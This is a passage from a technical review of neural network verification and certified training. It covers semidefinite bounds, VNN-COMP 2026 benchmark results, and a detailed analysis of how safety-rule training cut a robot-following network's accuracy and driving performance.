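For boxes, they suggest sum-of-squares methods, which extend the semidefinite program to products of more than two values. These give tighter bounds but need much larger matrices. If the next level included every product of two values as a row, the matrix for the 40-input network would grow from 281 rows to almost 40,000. If computing time grew with the cube of the number of rows, each pass would take nearly three million times as long. Sparse versions leave out most of the products and would need less computation. They also suggest combining semidefinite bounds with splitting.

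Later semidefinite work addresses related problems. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) imposes semidefinite constraints during training and reports a tenfold reduction in training time and memory compared with earlier methods. Its constraints limit how fast the output can change anywhere, so they bound the output only by distance from a point where it is known. With 40 inputs, each ranging from −1 to 1, the corners of the region are about 6.3 from the centre, and a bound based on the output at the centre is loose there unless the output changes very slowly.

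Two other papers concern verification after training. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepSDP, Fazlyab and colleagues' semidefinite method for safety specifications, as less accurate than other safety verifiers because its relaxation isn't always tight. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) adds new quadratic conditions to the existing semidefinite program for safety specifications.

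### What verifiers can decide over whole state spaces

For small systems, a verifier can often determine whether a specification holds over the whole region without a tight bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on three relevant benchmarks. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a controlled system stays safe from every state that its safety certificate accepts, and its queries cover the entire bounded state space. LSNC-ReLU tests whether a quadrotor controller meets the Lyapunov condition in ring-shaped parts of its region of attraction, using networks trained with the method of Shi and colleagues. ACAS Xu uses the ten published properties.

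| Benchmark | Inputs | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 80 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 | 139 | 47 |

The time limits averaged less than two minutes per query on each benchmark. A second tool, Vibecheck, also settled every query. The networks are tiny, with 275 parameters in LSNC-ReLU and at most about 4,000 in cersyve. For systems this small, an engineer has time to run a verifier over the whole state space after each round of training.

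Most of these proofs rely on splitting the input region. The competition included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds over the whole region without splitting it. It found all six cersyve counterexamples but proved none of the six properties that hold. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of 139. Linear bounds alone are thus too loose for most of these properties, even though none of the systems has more than six inputs.

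Network size matters less if the region is small. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where each region contains only slightly changed versions of a given picture.

Verifiers improve every year, but mostly by constant factors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* includes the α,β-CROWN team's report of a new technique that cuts the running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half. If the time grows eightfold with each input, as it does on the spheres, the speed must double three times to handle one more input in the same time. None of the descriptions of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition mentions a semidefinite method.

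The competition has also begun to cover requirements that compare several runs of one network, which the new specification format VNN-LIB 2.0 can express directly. In a benchmark that tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 queries. Finding a counterexample is usually easier than proving that none exists, so this result doesn't show how well the tools would prove monotonicity where it holds.

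The competition's organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a tool reports a proof, they can only compare its answer with those of other tools. On a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN received a penalty for one of its 60 answers, while Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, received none. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

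## What the penalty costs in accuracy and behaviour

A network can meet its specification everywhere and still do its job badly. Lechner and colleagues (2021) measured this drop in performance on a real robot and found that it made the robot useless at the strictest setting.

### A robot that follows a person

The robot has four wheels, a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. A person switches the robot on and off with gestures. While it is on, it should face the person from about one metre away. One network reads the gestures from camera images. The other, called the follow network, takes 541 LiDAR readings as input and chooses one of seven actions: stay still, or drive forward or backward, going straight, left or right.

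The follow network controls the motors directly, so it could drive into someone. Lechner and colleagues therefore enforced a rule that the robot must never drive forward when an object is within 20 cm in front of it. They used the safety-domain training described earlier, with interval bounds, and accepted any of the four other actions inside the regions. Each of about 240 rays in the middle of the scan has its own region, and three levels of strictness set the size of these regions:

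| Level | Readings of 0 to 20 cm | All other readings | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rule | No rule | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring rays | 0 to 3 m | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One ray | 0 to 3 m | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One ray | 0 to 4 m | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Training accuracy was measured on 2,705 scans and validation accuracy on another 570. In each scenario, the robot had to follow a person along a set path without a wrong manoeuvre. The level 1 network failed to get around boxes and through a narrow hallway. The level 2 network failed both of those scenarios and the one with a gate.

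The network trained without the rule drove best, but it was not safe. Lechner and colleagues constructed a scan with a large object 10 cm in front of the robot, and this network's output was to drive forward. No similar scan occurred in the seven scenarios. The networks trained with the rule provably don't make this error, but only for scans inside the regions. At levels 1 and 2, the regions exclude any scan with a reading above 3 m, so the proof doesn't cover an obstacle in a large room unless the software caps longer readings.

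The camera network had adversarial training instead, with changes of up to 1 or 2 steps in each colour value, which are too small for people to see. Its validation accuracy fell from 98.4% to 92.8% with the 1-step limit and 71.9% with the 2-step limit. Over seven scenarios, misread gestures switched the robot on or off by mistake 2 times without adversarial training, 2 times with the 1-step limit and 18 times with the 2-step limit. Validation accuracy is thus a rough guide to behaviour. The camera network made no more of these mistakes after a 5.6-point drop in accuracy, while the follow network failed two more scenarios after a 7.9-point drop.

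### Where the errors fall

Lechner and colleagues claim that training with a specification puts errors just outside the specified regions, whereas adversarial training scatters them. They reason that a network has to change its behaviour near the edge of a region. A specification has a few large regions, but adversarial training has a small one around every example, so its edges are everywhere.

The robot's behaviour gives this some support. The level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, the action the rule restricts, whereas the camera network misread between one and five gestures in each of its seven scenarios at the larger radius. Lechner and colleagues also point out that the level 2 network failed every scenario that the level 1 network failed. This is weak evidence, because if the level 2 network's three failures had fallen at random among the seven scenarios, they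 would have included the level 1 network's two failures one time in seven. The robot and camera networks also differ in their sensor, their task and how the researchers counted failures, so the type of training may not explain the contrast.

Their Theorem 1 is meant to prove part of the claim. Training stops once the worst loss in every region is at most a threshold δ. The theorem states that the expected loss on new inputs is then no higher inside the regions than outside. Its proof puts δ between the two:

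expected loss inside ≤ δ ≤ expected loss outside.

The left half follows from the stopping rule, given that labels in the data agree with the rule. For the right half, the proof assumes that the loss on new data is at least as high as the loss on the training examples, then uses the claim that this training loss is at least δ. But the theorem's stated assumption concerns the total loss:

average task loss + λ · average worst loss in the regions ≥ δ.

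The total loss can exceed δ even when the task loss doesn't. Suppose δ = 0.1, λ = 1, the task loss is 0.05 and the loss is 0.08 throughout every region. The total is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, so the assumption holds and training may stop. If the loss outside the regions is also 0.05, it is lower than the loss inside them, so the theorem's conclusion is false.

The proof works if the task loss alone is at least δ, because the expected loss over all new inputs is then at least δ. The average loss inside the regions is at most δ, so the average outside them must be at least δ. But this stronger assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it requires the network to fit its data no better than it meets the rule. It may not hold for the level 1 network, which classified 99.7% of its training scans correctly.

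The theorem also makes no comparison with ordinary training, so it can't show that the penalty caused the errors outside. A second argument, which is meant to show this, concludes that any input where the penalty raises the expected loss lies within some distance K of a region. (The printed inequality places such inputs at least K away, the reverse of what the argument needs.) This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that training at one point has no effect on the network's performance further than K away. The assumption can fail because all inputs share the same weights, and K can be so large that the conclusion barely restricts where those inputs lie.

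Lechner's doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations* (2022), leaves out the theorem and presents errors near the region only as an observation. A driving experiment in the thesis also weakens the other half of the claim. In it, a network steered a simulated car from camera images, with 100 runs in each of four conditions. The training data covered summer and winter but not autumn or night.

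| Training | Crashes, summer | Crashes, winter | Crashes, autumn | Crashes, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 36 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 78 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8 | 12 | 51 | 85 | 87 |

At the smallest radius, all the extra crashes happened in unfamiliar conditions. Adversarial training can therefore also concentrate errors, which Lechner describes as tied to particular conditions.

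### Larger networks and more seeds

Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether larger networks and newer training methods would reduce the cost. They trained 456 models for the same robot and for the driving task. For the follow network, they used four widths and five random seeds. The table gives mean validation accuracy, with the number of parameters at the top:

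| Level | 360,000 | 1.4 million | 3.2 million | 5.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 84.7% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 78.6% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 76.8% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| 3 | 51.8% | 52.8% | 53.3% | 53.9% |

Experience with the physical robot suggested that it needs at least 80% accuracy to drive acceptably. None of the networks trained with the rule averaged that much. The widest of them scored two to four points higher than the narrowest, but widening the networks trained without the rule also added two points, so the gap between the two groups hardly closed.

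In the repeated runs, levels 1 and 2 perform about equally well, with a standard deviation between seeds of up to 4.9 points. The first study had only one network per level, so its decline from level 1 to level 2 may have been due to chance, but the collapse at level 3 is far too large to explain that way.

Both studies also fail to control for training length. The networks without the rule trained for 20 passes through the data, and the others for 2,000. The original level 1 network got 99.7% of its training scans right but only 76.8% of new ones, a typical sign of overfitting. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the longer training. Training a network without the rule for 2,000 passes would show how much.

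Model size mattered more for the camera network. Lechner and colleagues tested it on 459 new images from another time and place. The largest model, a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, scored 85.9% after ordinary training. After adversarial training at ε = 8 with a method that also perturbs the weights, it scored 88.9% and withstood attacks of that size on 89.7% of the validation images. A much smaller transformer with ordinary training scored highest on the new images, at 94.1%, but had almost no robustness. The follow-up concludes that the loss of accuracy outweighs the improvements from the newer methods by an order of magnitude. That fits the driving results better than this one, in which the largest model became robust without losing accuracy.

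### Why accuracy falls

Other studies report smaller losses. ART changed about 4% of the advice from ACAS Xu networks, and the Safe Predictors of Mell and colleagues lost at most 0.2 points. The size of the loss also varies with the method, even when the rule stays the same. In the digit test by Flinkow and colleagues, DL2 lost 2.3 points and a fuzzy logic lost almost 12, with similar results under search.

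Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) state in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that safety has to reduce accuracy only where the rule conflicts with the data by forbidding every output that ranks the correct class first. Their method, SC-Net, adds a layer that checks each output while the system runs. If the output breaks the rule, the layer rearranges the scores and keeps the network's top class wherever the rule permits it.

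For example, suppose a higher score is better and a network scores "clear of conflict" 100, weak left 900, weak right 300, strong left 140 and strong right 500. This breaks property 2, because "clear of conflict" has the worst score. SC-Net can change the scores to 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500. The output then meets the property, and the advice is still weak left. Property 8, however, permits only two advisories, so if the network chooses any other, a correction has to change the advice.

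Leino and colleagues enforced nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks this way. Property 1 doesn't fit their method because it limits the value of a score instead of the order. On ART's test points, which carry the original networks' advice as labels, accuracy stayed at 100%. The nine rules therefore conflicted with none of these labels, and ART's loss of accuracy must have another cause. (Leino and colleagues put that loss at almost six points, but their figures match ART's accuracy without splitting.)

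Whether a network obeys a rule can have little effect on its accuracy. In the image test of SC-Net, a network's five highest-scoring classes had to belong to the same group, such as five kinds of flower. An ordinary network broke this rule on about 98% of images, and SC-Net removed every violation without changing the accuracy.

Conflict between the training labels and the safety rule can't explain much of the robot's loss at levels 1 and 2 either. The network provably never drives forward inside the regions, so it misclassifies every training scan there that is labelled "forward". It classified 99.7% of training scans correctly at level 1 and 97.1% at level 2, so at most 0.3% and 2.9% of them can conflict with the rule.

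An interval bound may be too loose to separate the region from ordinary scans. Each filter in the first layer of the follow network combines five neighbouring rays. If a filter computes their average, the result at level 2 can be anything up to 2.44 m, with one reading of at most 0.2 m and four of up to 3 m. The upper limit is 1.32 m at level 1, if all three close rays fall within the filter, and 3.24 m at level 3.

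If all five rays read 3 m on a clear path, their average is 3 m, which is above the range at levels 1 and 2 but inside it at level 3. If the later layers received only such averages, a network that met the rule at level 3 could not drive forward on this clear path either. The real network has many other filters, but the example shows how raising a limit from 3 to 4 m could do so much damage.

A loose bound can't be the cause of every loss in accuracy, because the digit and drone networks of Flinkow and colleagues also lost accuracy when trained with a search instead of a bound.

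**Physically impossible inputs.** The robot's regions let each reading vary independently, so they include scans in which the distance jumps between 0 and 4 m from one ray to the next, which no ordinary room would produce. Level 1 removes some of these scans by requiring three neighbouring rays to be close. This made no clear difference compared with level 2 in the follow-up, but the other 538 readings could still jump freely. A fair test would use a region limited to realistic scans, which is hard to describe with a box.

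*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives evidence that a network's size can decide whether training succeeds. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones, and the method trains it on a sound bound. The simplest network succeeded on a four-dimensional linear system in every configuration. On a benchmark with more complicated, nonpolynomial dynamics, the same network did not succeed within 10,000 passes, and only deeper ones did. These results are about meeting the safety specification, not accuracy on a separate task. For the follow network, extra width helped little, and the follow-up did not test extra depth.

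A simple construction shows that none of these causes makes a large loss unavoidable for the robot. Take the network without the rule and add one neuron for each protected ray x_i, measured in metres:

relu(0.3 − x_i).

This neuron is zero when the reading is above 0.3 m and at least 0.1 when it is 0.2 m or less. We can then subtract M times the sum of these neurons from all three "forward" scores, where M is a large constant. In any of the regions, at least one neuron is 0.1 or more, so each "forward" score drops by at least 0.1 · M. The inputs are bounded, so a large enough M pushes all three below the score for "stay". Interval bounds can prove this, even at level 3 and for impossible scans, because every added neuron is non-negative. If nothing in the protected directions is within 0.3 m, the network behaves exactly as before.

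So training happened to find networks that complied with the rule but drove badly. For a rule this simple, an engineer could also leave the network unchanged and add a check that blocks forward motion whenever a protected reading is below 20 cm.

### Meeting the rule by always being cautious

The level 3 network probably met its rule in the easiest way, by almost never driving forward. The dataset has about equal numbers of scans for each of the seven actions, so a network that never chooses any of the three forward actions can get at most 4/7 of them right, or 57.1%. The level 3 network scored 57.3% on its training data, which matches this limit apart from a small imbalance between the classes. A robot that can't drive forward can't follow anyone, so it fails all seven scenarios. The limit would also explain why even the widest network in the follow-up reached only 53.9% at level 3, since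 extra parameters can't raise accuracy above the limit if the network never chooses the forward actions.

Some networks in the follow-up probably also stopped driving forward. When Lechner and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother function, the networks trained without the rule scored between 71% and 73%. With the rule, they scored 52% to 54% at every width, even at level 1, which matches the scores at level 3. The follow-up suggests that certified training may need different settings. Counting how often each network chooses each action would show whether these networks had stopped driving forward.

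The task loss should counteract this, but its effect may be weak. Suppose a network gives "forward" a probability of 49% and "stay" 51% on every scan where forward is correct. It chooses the wrong action each time, yet its cross-entropy loss on these scans is only 0.71, compared with 1.95 for giving seven actions equal probability. If the penalty falls by more than the task loss rises, training moves towards the cautious network.

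Testing whether a network obeys the rule can't reveal the problem, because a network that never drives forward always passes. Engineers can compare the network's accuracy with the best score that a network without the restricted actions could reach, as in the calculation above. They can also change the training, as Shi and colleagues did with the extra loss term for their stable controllers. Sirman and colleagues recommend generating training data that include examples at the boundary. For the robot, these would include scans from narrow passages, where walls are close but driving forward is correct. The level 1 and level 2 networks failed in such places, but neither robot study tried adding these scans.
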